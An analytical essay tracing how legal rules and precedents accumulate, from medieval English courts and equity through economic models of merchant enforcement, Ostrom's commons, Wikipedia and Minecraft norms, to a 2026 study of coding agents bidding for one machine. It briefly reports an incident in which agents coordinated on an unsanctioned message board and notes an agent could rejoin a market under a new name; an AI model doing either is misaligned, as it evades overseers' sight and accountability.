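The royal courts kept their records on parchment rolls, which survive from 1194. A roll recorded the parties, the claim, the steps in the case and the result, but seldom the judges' reasons. Few people outside the courts could consult the rolls. Bracton did, and a notebook associated with him contains about two thousand entries copied from them. He preferred the decisions of judges a generation older than himself because he thought them better than the judges of his own day. He used old cases as examples of good law and felt free to ignore the ones he thought bad.

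Litigants used the rolls more simply, to prove that a court had already decided the same dispute. The statute of 1285 describes defendants who falsely claimed that an earlier jury had dealt with the matter, sent for the rolls to prove it, and kept collecting the rents in the meantime. Parliament set the penalty for this at double damages and a year in prison.

The arguments survive in the Year Books, notes in French of what lawyers and judges said in court, which run from the late thirteenth century to 1535. In one report from the late 1390s, which the Ames Foundation has translated, a married couple have sued together, and the lawyers argue over whether an objection to one spouse defeats the whole suit. Chief Justice Thirning says they must first decide whether the objection applies to the claim itself or only to the writ, and he thinks it applies only to the writ. A reader could learn from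 this how to plead, though reporters often left out who won.

Medieval judges took past decisions seriously but didn't consider themselves bound by them. They might regard a decision that went against the profession's shared opinion as a mistake. Members of this small profession trained together and remembered for decades what their colleagues had argued. Law reports stayed unreliable long after the Year Books ended. The eighteenth-century reporter Barnardiston supposedly used to fall asleep in court, and the lawyers behind him would write nonsense in his notebook. Prompt, regular reports began only in 1785, and the profession did not set up a council to publish them until 1865. The House of Lords, the final court of appeal, let members with no legal training vote on appeals until 1844.

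The House of Lords firmly settled that its own decisions bound it in *London Street Tramways v London County Council* (1898). The company wanted to reopen a question the Lords had decided four years earlier, about the price of its lines. Lord Halsbury admitted that a binding rule might cause hardship in some cases, but thought it would be worse if parties could reargue every question. In the Practice Statement of 1966, the Lords announced that they would depart from an earlier decision when it seemed right, because following precedent too rigidly could cause injustice and hold back the law's development. The strict rule had bound the highest court for 68 of the common law's roughly eight hundred years. Lower courts still had to follow the Lords, and the Court of Appeal has generally followed its own decisions since 1944.

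For most of its history, then, common law accumulated without strict *stare decisis*. Agents might not need it either, but they would need a substitute for that small profession, because an agent that forgets each case when the session ends can't pass on a shared opinion about which decisions were mistakes.

### Equity and the rebuilding of the courts

The standard writs eventually became an obstacle. By 1830 there were about 72 forms of action, each with its own writ, procedure and precedents. A plaintiff had to choose one at the start and could not change it later, so somebody with a good case could lose by picking the wrong form. A plaintiff whose case fitted no form had no remedy.

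People who could not get justice in the common-law courts petitioned the king, and in time their petitions went to the chancellor. In one petition printed by the Ames Foundation, a parson named Simon Hilgay complains that no common-law court will give him a remedy because his opponent has so many powerful supporters. He obtained four writs summoning the people he named to Chancery. The chancellor's own court grew out of petitions like this, and it could order people to keep a promise or to manage property honestly for someone else's benefit, whereas the common-law courts mostly awarded money.

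At first, chancellors decided each petition according to conscience, with few fixed rules. The seventeenth-century lawyer John Selden joked that this was like measuring cloth by the length of the current chancellor's foot. Later chancellors responded by following precedent. Equity, as lawyers call this body of law, had begun as a remedy for rigid rules, but by the early nineteenth century it had accumulated its own and become notoriously slow and technical. The common-law judges and the chancellor had earlier clashed over whose orders prevailed, and the cases left this unresolved until James I decreed in favour of Chancery in 1616.

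The common-law courts also got around the old forms by accepting fictions. Ejectment, for example, was originally an action for tenants who had been thrown out of a property. Owners who wanted to prove their title invented a tenant, alleged that another invented man had thrown him out, and had the court decide who owned the land. The judges allowed this because the proper actions were so slow. Such fictions gave modern results without changing the old rules, but they made the system very hard to understand. Maitland remarks that anyone who wanted to explain it rationally had to start from a remote age.

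The courts also found it hard to discard old procedures. In 1817 a man accused of murder by the victim's brother demanded trial by battle, and the next year the judges had to accept that this was still the law. Parliament abolished it in 1819. In 1833 it abolished wager of law and, in a single section of a statute, 60 named forms of action. The Judicature Acts of 1873 and 1875 completed these reforms. They merged the old common-law courts and Chancery into one system, in which every judge could apply both law and equity, and equity prevailed in a conflict. They also let plaintiffs state their claims in ordinary words.

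In about forty years, Parliament replaced procedures that had accumulated since Henry II, but it left most of the judge-made law on who owed what to whom unchanged. Maitland said that the separate forms of action "still rule us from their graves" because much of that law had developed within them.

### From a mail coach to a motor car

In 1842 Winterbottom, a mail-coach driver left lame when his coach broke down, sued Wright in an English court. Wright had a contract with the Postmaster General to supply the coach and keep it in repair. The judges held that Wright owed a duty of care only to the Postmaster General, because Winterbottom was not a party to the contract. One judge, Lord Abinger, feared that otherwise every passenger, and even people passing on the road, could sue.

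Ten years later, a similar question reached New York's highest court in *Thomas v Winchester*. According to the opinion in CALI's *Developments in Tort Law and Early Products Liability Law*, Mrs Thomas's husband bought what he thought was her medicine, extract of dandelion, from a local druggist. The jar contained belladonna, a poison, and she nearly died. Winchester, whose business had mislabelled the jar, had sold it to a dealer and had no contract with the family. The court distinguished *Winterbottom* rather than rejecting it, on the ground that a mislabelled poison puts human life in imminent danger and a badly built carriage ordinarily does not. Winchester therefore owed a duty to whoever eventually took the medicine.

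Edward Levi, an American law professor, follows this line of cases in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). He thinks legal categories often go through three stages. Courts build a category by comparing cases, then sort new cases into or out of it, and finally give it up when the sorting no longer makes sense. Here the category was things dangerous in themselves, and the New York court sorted the cases that followed.

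| Year | What caused the injury or damage | Was its maker liable to people outside the contract? |
|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Mislabelled poison | Yes |
| 1870 | Balance wheel on a circular saw | No |
| 1873 | Steam boiler | No |
| 1882 | Painters' scaffold | Yes |
| 1908 | Bottle of aerated water | Yes |
| 1909 | Restaurant coffee urn | Yes |
| 1916 | Car with a defective wheel | Yes |

It is hard to see why a coffee urn is dangerous in itself and a steam boiler is not. The judges did have reasons in particular cases. The man who bought the balance wheel knew it was flawed, for instance, and the builder of the scaffold knew workmen would stand on it. Gradually the cases came to depend less on the kind of object and more on who was likely to use it.

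The last case was *MacPherson v Buick*. MacPherson had bought his car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick. He was hurt when a wooden wheel collapsed. Another company had made the wheel, but Buick could have found the weakness by inspecting it. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that a thing counts as dangerous if it is reasonably certain to put life and limb at risk when carelessly made. This covers most machines, so the exception replaced much of the rule. Cardozo overruled none of the earlier decisions and presented his rule as the principle behind them, but the chief judge read the same precedents and dissented.

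The change took 74 years from *Winterbottom* and 64 from *Thomas*. Britain's highest court made a similar change in 1932, and Mississippi's did so only in 1966. The New York court needed only the seven decisions in the table, about one a decade. During the long wait, people injured by saws and boilers often got nothing from the makers.

These cases fit Gennaioli and Shleifer's theory fairly well, as judges kept the old rule and added facts it had ignored. But the cases are famous and aren't a random sample. According to *Reason and Precedent in the Law*, writers typically treat them as "a classic specimen of legal reasoning".

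### A rule that did not settle

In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (2010), Niblett, Posner and Shleifer avoided this problem by collecting every decision they could find on one rule. Posner and Shleifer had both published arguments that common law tends to improve, so they had no obvious reason to want the opposite result.

Niblett and colleagues studied the economic loss rule, under which people who have lost only money can't sue in tort and have to rely on a contract. For example, if a builder fits a window badly, the owner can't sue in tort if the only loss is the cost of refitting it, but can if rain comes in and ruins the furniture. They thought the rule was probably efficient in construction, because owners and builders can agree in advance who will bear such losses.

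They read 461 decisions by state appeal courts in construction disputes between 1970 and 2005 and recorded whether each court had applied the rule or made an exception. Nearly all states accept some exceptions, such as the one for fraud. The researchers called an exception idiosyncratic if only a few courts accepted it and another court had applied the rule on similar facts. For example, courts in Colorado let homeowners sue builders in tort where courts in neighbouring Utah did not. If the law was converging on an efficient rule, idiosyncratic exceptions should have become rarer.

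They became rarer until the mid-1990s, when they accounted for about 10% of cases, and then became more common again. Niblett and colleagues note that if they had written the paper ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged. The later exceptions were mostly ones that other courts had already considered and rejected. Over the whole period, courts applied the rule in 63% of cases, a generally recognized exception in 25% and an idiosyncratic one in 12%.

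The five states with the most cases also moved in different directions.

| State | Cases | Share with any exception | Trend in exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 56 | 32% | Rising |
| Florida | 47 | 40% | Rising |
| New York | 44 | 16% | Rising |
| California | 34 | 53% | Falling |
| Ohio | 32 | 38% | Not reported |

Construction is much the same business across the United States, and its technology changed little in these years. The researchers checked whether region, economic growth, judges' politics or the way states choose judges explained the pattern, and none did. Sympathy may explain part of the pattern. Courts made idiosyncratic exceptions in 18% of cases where a weak plaintiff, such as a homeowner, sued a strong defendant, and in 7% of cases where both sides were strong.

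According to Niblett and colleagues, the law didn't converge mainly because courts kept distinguishing earlier cases. In New York's product cases, this practice gradually produced a broader principle, but here it produced exceptions that other courts rejected. Experience helped somewhat. States with more cases made fewer idiosyncratic exceptions, and a state's first ten decisions contained more of them than its later ones. But about three quarters of the idiosyncratic exceptions since 1997 came from states that had heard at least ten cases.

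The study has limits. There were only 57 idiosyncratic exceptions in 36 years, and the rise after 1995 is statistically weak, though somewhat clearer if one also counts cases in which a court approved an exception but found that it didn't apply. The rule also lies on a disputed border between contract and tort, where judges had more room to disagree than in most of the law. And no state's courts have to follow another's, so the law may have been settled within some states while the country stayed divided. Groups of agents working in separate codebases might likewise each develop a stable rule, and an agent that moved between them would find that the rules conflicted.

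Farnsworth's *The Economic Loss Rule* describes how the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, eventually tried to bring order to the rule by drafting a restatement that would give it a clear purpose. A restatement doesn't bind courts, but they can adopt it one case at a time.

### Bentham's objection

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and law reformer, thought that judge-made law was unjust even when it produced a good rule. In an essay of 1792 he compared judges to a man who trains his dog by waiting until it does something he dislikes and then beating it. Bentham complained that judges make law in the same way, since the first person to break a rule learns about it from the punishment. He wanted a complete written code that everyone could read in advance.

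Buick could have made the same complaint. It sold MacPherson's car in 1910, six years before the decision. As late as 1915, a federal appeals court in New York ruled for Cadillac in a case about a broken car wheel. A careful lawyer in 1910 might well have told Buick that it owed no duty to people who bought its cars from dealers.

The traditional reply, which the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone made famous, was that judges don't make law but declare what it has always been. On this view Buick broke an old rule that nobody had yet stated clearly, which is hard to believe when the chief judge of the same court thought there was no such rule. William Murray, later the judge Lord Mansfield, had given a better reply as a barrister in 1744. He argued that a statute can seldom cover every case, while the common law "works itself pure" as judges apply its principles. Under a code, too,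 somebody has to decide the cases that the drafters didn't foresee, and one side will lose. If judges take only small steps from well-known cases, the loser has at least had some warning.

Bentham's objection is strongest where a court punishes. It is weaker in a case like *MacPherson*, where the injury had already happened and the court had to leave the cost with one side or the other. A court can also separate the rule from the penalty by announcing a new rule for future cases only, as American courts have sometimes done. Anyone who settles disputes between agents could do the same. But the party who brings the case may then have the better argument and still lose, and if that happened every time, few would bother to challenge a bad rule.

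### What one country's history can show

The English case shows that a large body of law can grow out of particular disputes without a plan of the whole, but not how often this happens. People study common law because it survived and spread, and they know far less about the law of the shire and hundred courts, which lost their business to the king's courts. England also never tried judge-made law without legislation, since Parliament stepped in as early as 1285 and rebuilt the courts in the nineteenth century. A wealthy and literate legal profession grew up over the same period, and we can't tell how the law would have developed without it.

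For agents, the most important part of this history is that enforcement came before most of the law. Henry II's sheriffs were putting people back on their land in the twelfth century, and most of the law of trusts, contract and negligence came later, from courts that could already make people obey. Similarly, the agents that settled on breaking ties by task number already had an auction that researchers had built for them. This order doesn't prove that rules need an enforcer before they can accumulate. Maitland mentions that even before the Norman Conquest, the old local courts had a rule that sent a man with many accusations against him to the ordeal, while others could clear themselves by oath. But so little of that law survives that it is hard to say how far it had developed. Better evidence would have to come from people who built up rules without a king to enforce them, as medieval merchants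 are often said to have done in their own courts.

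## Enforcement without a state

The idea that merchants could enforce rules without a king owes much of its influence to an economic model. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how medieval merchants could trust strangers from distant towns when no ruler's officers could reach a cheat who had gone home. They had in mind the fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, which were at the centre of international trade around 1200. Their model includes a judge to rule on disputes but doesn't require officers to enforce the rulings.

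### A judge who keeps a list of debtors

In a simple version of the model, two merchants meet and each can be honest or cheat. If both are honest, each earns 10. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns 30, and the partner loses 20. If both cheat, which amounts to not trading, neither earns anything.

Merchants who trade with each other every week have a reason to be honest, because a victim can retaliate. In a large community, two merchants may never meet again. They can still have a reason to be honest if everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, because the next merchant a cheat meets can punish the cheat. But if merchants know only about their own trades, the model predicts that they will all cheat every time.

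The judge supplies the missing information. Before trading, each merchant pays the judge a fee, say 2, to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment. If neither has, they trade. If one cheats, the victim can complain, which costs 8, and the judge orders the cheat to pay damages. The judge can't force anyone to pay, but records unpaid judgments and reports them to anyone who asks. Other merchants then refuse to deal with the debtor, who has no future trade to lose and would cheat them. Only merchants who asked about their partner beforehand may complain, so few will want to skip the fee.

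To deter cheating, the award must cost the cheat at least 20, because cheating brings in 20 more than honest trade. It must also be worth at least 8 to the victim, who otherwise won't complain. But it can't cost the cheat more than being shut out of future trade would, or the cheat won't pay. Each honest trade is worth 8 after the fee, so this upper limit depends on how many more trades the cheat can expect.

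| Chance of another trade after each one | Further trades expected | Their value | Awards that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 19 | None |
| 80% | 4 | 32 | 20 to 32 |
| 90% | 9 | 72 | 20 to 72 |

At 70%, any award large enough to deter cheating is too large for the cheat to pay willingly. If an honest trade is worth 1 to each side, the general condition is

(1 − *Q*) × *δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ the larger of *α* − 1 and *f*(*C*).

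Here *Q* is the fee, *δ* is the weight of the next trade relative to this one (in the table, the chance of another trade), *α* is what a cheat earns and *C* is the cost of complaining. *J* is the award and *f*(*J*) is what paying it costs the cheat. *J* and *f*(*J*) differ if, for example, a merchant has to sell land in a hurry to pay. If half the value is lost this way and complaining costs 18, the cheat would have to give up 36 for the victim to recover that cost. With an 80% chance of another trade, the cheat would rather leave the debt unpaid.

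When the condition holds, nobody cheats, so nobody complains and merchants pay only the fee. The condition can hold even when the temptation to cheat is strong. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, the fee takes a third of the profit, and half of any payment is lost. Merchants still do better by trading honestly if *δ* is at least 0.9.

A corrupt judge might threaten to list an honest merchant as a debtor unless the merchant pays a bribe. Merchants can defeat this threat if they expect that paying once will bring a new demand every time. In the 80% example, a merchant who gave in could make at most 28 by cheating that day, less the bribe, and would give up future trade worth 32. The merchant does better to refuse and miss one trade, and the judge then loses a fee. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be harder to stop a real debtor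 from bribing the judge to hide the debt, and left that problem open.

### The merchants had courts and lords

The legal historian Kadens writes in *The Medieval Law Merchant* that real fairs belonged to kings, counts and abbeys, whose officers inspected goods, collected tolls and provided a court. In the early thirteenth century, merchants at the Champagne fairs took contract disputes to the same church or secular authorities that had witnessed their contracts. From 1274 they preferred the court of the fair wardens, but the ruler appointed the wardens, who weren't necessarily merchants. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015) states more bluntly that the fairs had no private judges.

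The wardens' bans on merchants resemble the boycott in the model, but the wardens began to use them regularly to enforce contracts only in the 1260s and 1270s, when international merchants were already trading less at the fairs. The Church seems to have thought of such bans first, to keep out traders from regions that sympathised with heretics. Even Milgrom and colleagues mention that the fairs controlled entry and that officials locked up merchants they caught cheating.

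Some merchants did judge one another. Flemish guilds trading at English fairs told their members to bring disputes among themselves to a judge the guild had elected. Kadens notes that this is evidence against a common merchant law, because the members wanted their own town's law. Customs that looked alike also differed in detail. When a ship sank, the cargo's owner owed freight only on what was saved under most maritime codes, but Lübeck law had one rule setting freight at half the usual rate and another setting it at the full rate. The claim that merchants shared a universal law first appeared in England in 1473, and lawyers took it up in the seventeenth century to argue over which courts should hear which cases.

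*One More Time With Feeling* disputes this, defending the law merchant and rejecting the objection that private arbitration always relies on state courts in the background. But Kadens (2004) had already made a more careful argument than the word "myth" suggests. *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* argues that merchants had customs, which courts sometimes applied, but that those customs might have failed if public authorities had not kept order.

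The model is historically inaccurate, but its logic is sound. A record can make honesty profitable where nobody can use force, if the conditions hold. Medieval merchants had many ways to learn about one another. Brokers and innkeepers vouched for their clients, and notaries read contracts aloud in the marketplace. But merchants often lacked an effective boycott. In the mid-fourteenth century the Hanseatic League, an association of German trading towns, expelled a merchant in Bruges named Tideman Bloumeroot and forbade its members to go into partnership with him. He became a citizen of Bruges, set up as a moneychanger and died ten years later as one of the richest men in town.

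The model assumes that a debtor never earns anything again. If an excluded merchant could instead earn 5 per trade elsewhere, exclusion at 80% would cost only 12 (the difference between 8 and 5, over four trades), and a merchant would do better to accept it than to pay any award large enough to deter cheating. An AI agent could even return to the same market under a new name, with a clean record.

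### A shared standard of wrongdoing

The law merchant model also assumes that everybody agrees on what cheating is. Suppose agents sharing a machine have agreed not to help any agent that wrongly kills another's job. One of them kills a job that has produced no output for an hour, and the others disagree about whether this was wrong. If only half of them withhold help, the penalty may be too small to matter, and agents that can't predict the reaction have little reason to change their behaviour.

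In 2012 Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast studied this problem in a model with two buyers and one seller. The seller sometimes has a chance to save money in a way that makes the goods worthless to one buyer. A boycott by that buyer alone would not deter the seller, but a one-period boycott by both buyers would. Nobody can make the buyers act together, and each has a private view of what counts as a wrong, which the seller and the other buyer can't practically discover. Hadfield and Weingast add an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or acceptable but cannot punish anyone.

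A buyer who has suffered no harm still has a reason to join a boycott. Joining shows the other buyers that this one thinks the public classification is worth supporting. If the buyer kept buying from the seller, the others would conclude that the arrangement had lost its support, and the boycott would no longer threaten the seller.

Whether this is reason enough depends on how often the institution condemns the acts that the buyer minds. Suppose the buyer pays 60 for goods worth 100, and a seller who fears no punishment cheats the buyer 20% of the time. The buyer gains 20 a period on average, so a one-period boycott costs 20. If the institution would condemn half of the acts the buyer minds, deterrence saves 10 a period, or 40 over the four further periods the buyer expects, which is more than the boycott costs. If it would condemn only a fifth, deterrence saves 16 in total, and the buyer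 is better off tolerating the cheating.

Hadfield and Weingast infer from this what the institution must be like. Its rules have to be general and fairly stable so that people can predict how it will classify new cases. It needs a single body with the last word, because conflicting verdicts would split the boycott. Its reasoning should give the same result whoever applies it, and those people should have no stake in the outcome. They also expect it to reason in public and to let the parties explain circumstances that only they know about.

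The institution must also protect everyone whose help it needs to punish wrongdoers, but it needn't protect anyone else. If two rich buyers can deter the seller on their own, the institution can leave a poor third buyer unprotected. It could also leave out an agent that contributes nothing to a boycott.

In the model, such an institution is enough to make scattered punishment work. Hadfield and Weingast think some ambiguity would be tolerable but haven't proved how much. They also don't explain where the institution comes from. Its content could accumulate, since they allow it to consist of past decisions and a method for applying them to new cases. But they distinguish it from customs that emerge from repeated dealings, because somebody has to be able to state the rules and change them deliberately.

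### How villages policed their commons

Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, studied people who had enforced rules on their neighbours for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that shared a pasture, forest, fishery or water supply. Each user gains by taking more, but the resource runs out if everyone does. A shared GPU presents a similar problem, although its capacity becomes available again as soon as the jobs stop.

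In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Compliance was easy to check, and the official who fined offenders kept half of the money. In the systems that lasted, the users or people who answered to them did the monitoring. This often took little effort, because a farmer waiting for his turn to use an irrigation canal will naturally watch whether the farmer before him stops on time.

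Penalties usually started small and rose with repeated or serious offences. In some Japanese villages, the guards patrolling the common land might let an offender off for a little cash and some sake. The village could eventually cut off or banish someone who kept breaking the rules. Ostrom thought small first penalties made sense because even honest people break a rule by mistake or in an emergency. A small fine reminds them of the rule and reassures everyone else that somebody is checking, without turning the offender against the system.

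Disputes were also easy to settle. In Valencia, farmers who share irrigation canals have for centuries taken their disputes to a water court that meets weekly outside the cathedral. They argue their cases without lawyers, and the court decides on the spot. A rule about taking turns can leave some cases unclear if users can get a quick ruling on them.

Ostrom also looked at failures. At Bodrum, in Turkey, large trawlers fished in coastal waters that were closed to them, and local fishermen couldn't keep newcomers out. At Mawelle, in Sri Lanka, fishermen took turns at the best places on the beach and successfully policed the order themselves, but they couldn't control who joined. Officials failed to enforce a legal limit on the number of nets, and so many people bought nets that each net earned very little.

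The successful communities were mostly small and stable, and people expected their children to use the same land or water. They weren't entirely independent of the state, since one condition on Ostrom's list is that governments accept the users' right to make their own rules. AI agents could copy the monitoring fairly easily, but penalties that rise with each offence would require the agents to have lasting identities.

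### Early rules on Wikipedia

Online communities leave more complete records than villages do. In *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, Heaberlin and DeDeo (2015) studied the pages that set out how editors of the English-language Wikipedia should behave. Starting from the page "Assume good faith", they followed links to others of this kind and found 1,976 pages joined by 17,235 links. Only 169 were official policies or guidelines. Most of the rest were essays in which editors gave advice or interpreted the rules.

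They measured each page's centrality as the chance that someone clicking links at random would land on it, and traced this back year by year to 2001. The ranking changed little. For pages that already existed in 2001, the correlation between centrality in 2001 and 2015 was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. The twenty most central pages in 2015 all dated from 2006 or earlier, and eleven of them dated from before 2004, when Wikipedia had less than 3% of the active editors it had at its peak in 2007.

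A small group of early users therefore wrote the rules that tens of thousands of later users worked under. Heaberlin and DeDeo offer several explanations. The first rules may have been good, or people who disliked them may not have joined. Early editors may also have written rules that suited themselves. Later editors who disagreed could add an interpretation more easily than they could displace a page that everyone already linked to.

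Many old pages never attracted much attention, so age alone didn't make a page important. The study tracked links, so a page could keep its place in the network even if editors rewrote its text. Wikipedia's norms also differ from precedents because editors usually write them to meet a general need rather than to settle a particular dispute.

The twenty central pages include those on administrators, on blocking users and on the Arbitration Committee, which hears serious disputes. All three date from before 2005. The volunteers relied on disapproval alone only briefly before they gave some people the power to block others.

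### Rules on 5,216 game servers

*Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (Frey and Sumner, 2018) studied a much larger number of communities, on amateur-run servers for the video game Minecraft. Strangers build together on these servers, but they can also steal, vandalise or use up the computer's memory. Each server starts with almost no rules, and its administrator can add them by installing plugins, small programs that ban users, protect property or log who changed what.

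Frey and Sumner's software contacted 370,000 servers several times a day for two years. Most had disconnected, lasted less than a month or didn't report their rules in full, which left 5,216. Frey and Sumner counted each server's plugins and the kinds of problem these addressed. They treated the administrator's limit on simultaneous users as the server's intended size. They measured success by the size of the core group, the people who returned at least once a week for four weeks in a row. Only 35% of servers attracted a core group larger than the administrator alone, and fewer than 5% attracted more than four people.

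Servers that aimed to be larger had more rules. Servers with more rules also had larger core groups, but only among the larger servers. The same was true of rules that rationed memory and processing power. Frey and Sumner read this as support for the view, developed from Ostrom's work, that larger communities have more rules because their problems are harder to manage. But that view also predicts a greater variety of rules in larger communities, and they found that variety fell with size once they accounted for the number of rules.

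The study can't show that rules cause success. Frey and Sumner argue that a server could hardly keep a large core group without solving its resource problems first, but they accept that a popular server might acquire more rules, or that a charismatic administrator might produce both the popularity and the rules. The study also provides little evidence about enforcement among equals. One person owns each server, pays for it and can ban anyone, and larger servers relied more on plugins that strengthened the owner's control. Players could protect themselves by moving to another server, which they could do easily and without losing their identity.

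Equals can enforce rules on one another in very small groups. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (2019) describes friends who play Minecraft with no installed rules and scold anyone who misbehaves. This works because they know one another outside the game, so someone who leaves the server still has to face the others.

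## Coding agents that negotiate over one shared machine

Five coding agents that meet round after round form a group about as small as those friends, but they have no ties outside their work. In *SCARCE* (October 2026), Kumar and colleagues made groups like this compete for one machine and recorded the agents' messages to one another. The experiment is the most direct test so far of whether coding agents build up rules and precedents. It was motivated partly by the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An account pieced together after such an incident can't show when the agents' arrangements formed or what kept them going.

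### Five agents, one machine

Each of the five agents has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. Agents may not take the working copy apart, so they have to run it to learn what it does. They must all work on the same machine, one at a time. In September 2026, the best model on the public leaderboard fully solved only 4.5% of the tasks.

In the basic setting, an agent gets 25 minutes and 1,000 credits for each task. Before it can run any command, it must ask for a slot of up to five minutes, which starts a round of negotiation. Each agent that wants the machine states which place in the queue it wants, how long a slot it wants, and how many credits it bids. It gives its reasons and may then send private messages to the others. Finally, each agent casts a ballot ranking them all, and a scheduling program turns the ballots into a queue.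 An agent pays its bid when its slot begins, whatever place it got. The deadline clock stops during negotiation but runs while an agent waits in the queue. When everyone's time is up, each agent gets a written report on how it did, and all five start on new programs. A run lasts up to four tasks.

Kumar and colleagues told the agents to rank one another mainly by bid, and secondarily by the length of each slot. In one opening round, three agents running GLM-5.3 each asked to go first for two minutes. They bid 250, 220 and 150, and immediately agreed to go in that order. But they had no rule for equal bids, or for cases where ranking by price would leave an agent too little time to use its slot, so they had to work out those rules themselves.

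### What counted as an institution

To list the agents' behaviours, Kumar and colleagues had a language model sort the transcripts using ideas from economics and game theory, then merged or dropped categories by hand until 21 remained. They counted a behaviour as institutional if the agents had come up with it themselves and it was meant to shape later rounds. Ten of the 21 met this definition. Seven of these concern relations between particular agents, such as returning favours, joining coalitions and protecting a reputation. The other three apply to the whole group: making or citing rules, giving way for the common good, and going along with the majority.

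Some of these classifications are debatable. An agent that gives way once because another is about to run out of time makes a rule only if somebody later relies on it. Kumar and colleagues class "shortest job first" as an ordinary scheduling method rather than an institution, but agents in one group still cited it as binding after about thirty rounds.

Three language models labelled the rounds, and a round could carry several labels. One of the three, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also among the eight models tested. The figures below give the percentage of rounds in the first task that showed each behaviour. They are rough, because Kumar and colleagues don't report how often the three models agreed or whether a person checked their labels.

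| Model | Reciprocity | Forming a coalition | Staying loyal to a coalition | Protecting a reputation | Making rules | Shortest job first | Closest deadline first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 11 | 30 | 19 | 44 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 32 | 30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 26 | 18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 50 | 32 |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | – | – | – | – | 41 | 7 |
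| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | – | – | – | 14 | 2 |
| Haiku 4.5 | – | – | – | – | 2 | 29 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | – | – | – | – | 15 | 6 |

The first four models are recent and large. Kimi K2.6 is an older large model, and the last three are cheaper models built for efficiency. All eight used ordinary scheduling rules, but only the recent large models regularly made deals. When Kumar and colleagues let Luna reason for longer, it used a wider range of scheduling arguments but still showed no reciprocity, coalitions or concern for reputation. Size may matter, since Kimi K3 is more than twice as large as K2.6, but the researchers leave the cause open.

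The smallest percentages are based on few rounds. In one set of runs for which Kumar and colleagues give totals, GLM-5.3 had 237 rounds and Luna had only 83.

### Memory and the people who designed it

GLM-5.3 agents formed coalitions in 27% of rounds when they could see earlier rounds, and in none when they couldn't. Without that history, reciprocity fell from 18% to 0%, and loyalty and reputation each fell from 6% to 0%. Some of this was bound to happen, because an agent can't return a favour it has no record of. The instructions also contributed, because Kumar and colleagues told agents without a history not to claim, or act as though, anyone had said anything before. These agents could still have proposed deals for later rounds, but the judges found none.

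A language model condensed the older rounds for the agents that had a history. Kumar and colleagues instructed it to retain promises about future rounds almost word for word, along with references to earlier rounds and any agreed way of breaking ties, so its role was much like a law reporter's. In the AI Village, by contrast, an agent's own memory file kept the verdict against Claude Code but lost the correction. The precedents in *SCARCE* therefore accumulated, but in a record that researchers had designed to preserve them.

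This comparison seems to cover memory between rounds of a single task. The evidence on whether rules build up over several tasks is mixed. When agents could revise their bids during a negotiation, the share of exchanges in which they made or cited rules rose from 33% in the first task to 48% in the second and 73% in the third. When bids were fixed, the share fell from 48% to 43% and then 37%.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that when agents can keep revising their bids, haggling becomes burdensome and they turn to settled rules instead. It isn't obvious what the burden was, since negotiating used up none of their time. The measure also combines new rules with citations of old ones, so the rise to 73% could mean that agents were adding rules or that they kept repeating the same few.

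### Arguing from earlier rounds

In one simple case, an agent adopted the tie-break by task number because it was "the only rule every reasoning block can replicate without coordination", meaning each agent could work out the order alone and get the same answer as the rest. The agent that later cited the rule as established placed itself third and a rival fourth. But it also noted that most ballots already cast had the same order, so it may have been following the majority more than the precedent.

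Some groups made exceptions to the rule that the highest bid goes first. In round 12 of one GLM-5.3 run, the agents agreed to make an exception for a task that needed only four seconds, which they later called the lifeboat precedent. In round 19, one agent bid 1,000 for a five-minute slot, twice what the others had bid. Another agent needed two minutes and had less than 400 seconds left, so it would have run out of time if it had waited. Other agents cited round 12 and argued for putting it first because the high bidder could easily wait. This extended the precedent from a four-second delay to a two-minute one.

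The most lawyerly argument came from a group of agents running Kimi K3. By round 28 they had settled on an order for breaking ties between bids. The shorter slot went first, then the closer deadline, then the lower task number. In round 31 two agents tied at 1,000 credits. One wanted 120 seconds and had about 225 seconds left before its deadline. The other wanted 150 seconds and had about 152 left.

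The shorter-slot rule favoured the agent with the 120-second slot. The agent with the longer slot objected that in round 28 the shorter slot had also had the closer deadline, so the group had never had to choose between slot length and deadline. It also calculated that if it went first, it could use its full 150 seconds and its rival would still get 75, but if it went second, it would get only 32, too few to be useful. Its rival answered that it had lost a tie to this same agent under the rule in round 19 and had accepted the result, so the rule should also apply when it favoured the rival. Two other agents, which had no time left and nothing to gain, supported applying the rule.

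The objecting agent distinguishes round 28 as a lawyer would, by arguing that the deadlines were now reversed. By the agents' figures, the exception would have allowed 225 seconds of work on the machine, compared with 152 under the rule. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, law improves when judges add facts like this one to a rule, so the agents' respect for precedent may have kept them from a better rule. However, Kumar and colleagues chose these exchanges as illustrations and don't report how often agents argue this way.

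The exception for urgent tasks also has a weakness. In round 8 of a GLM-5.2 run, the highest bidder cited its own concession in round 6 and gave up first place to an agent that needed 175 seconds and had less than one second to spare. But a third agent needed 90 seconds and had 245 left, so it would run out of time if it waited for the 175-second task to finish. The precedent gave the agents no way to decide which of the two should go first. By round 22, they were supporting the lowest bidder for first place on grounds of urgency.

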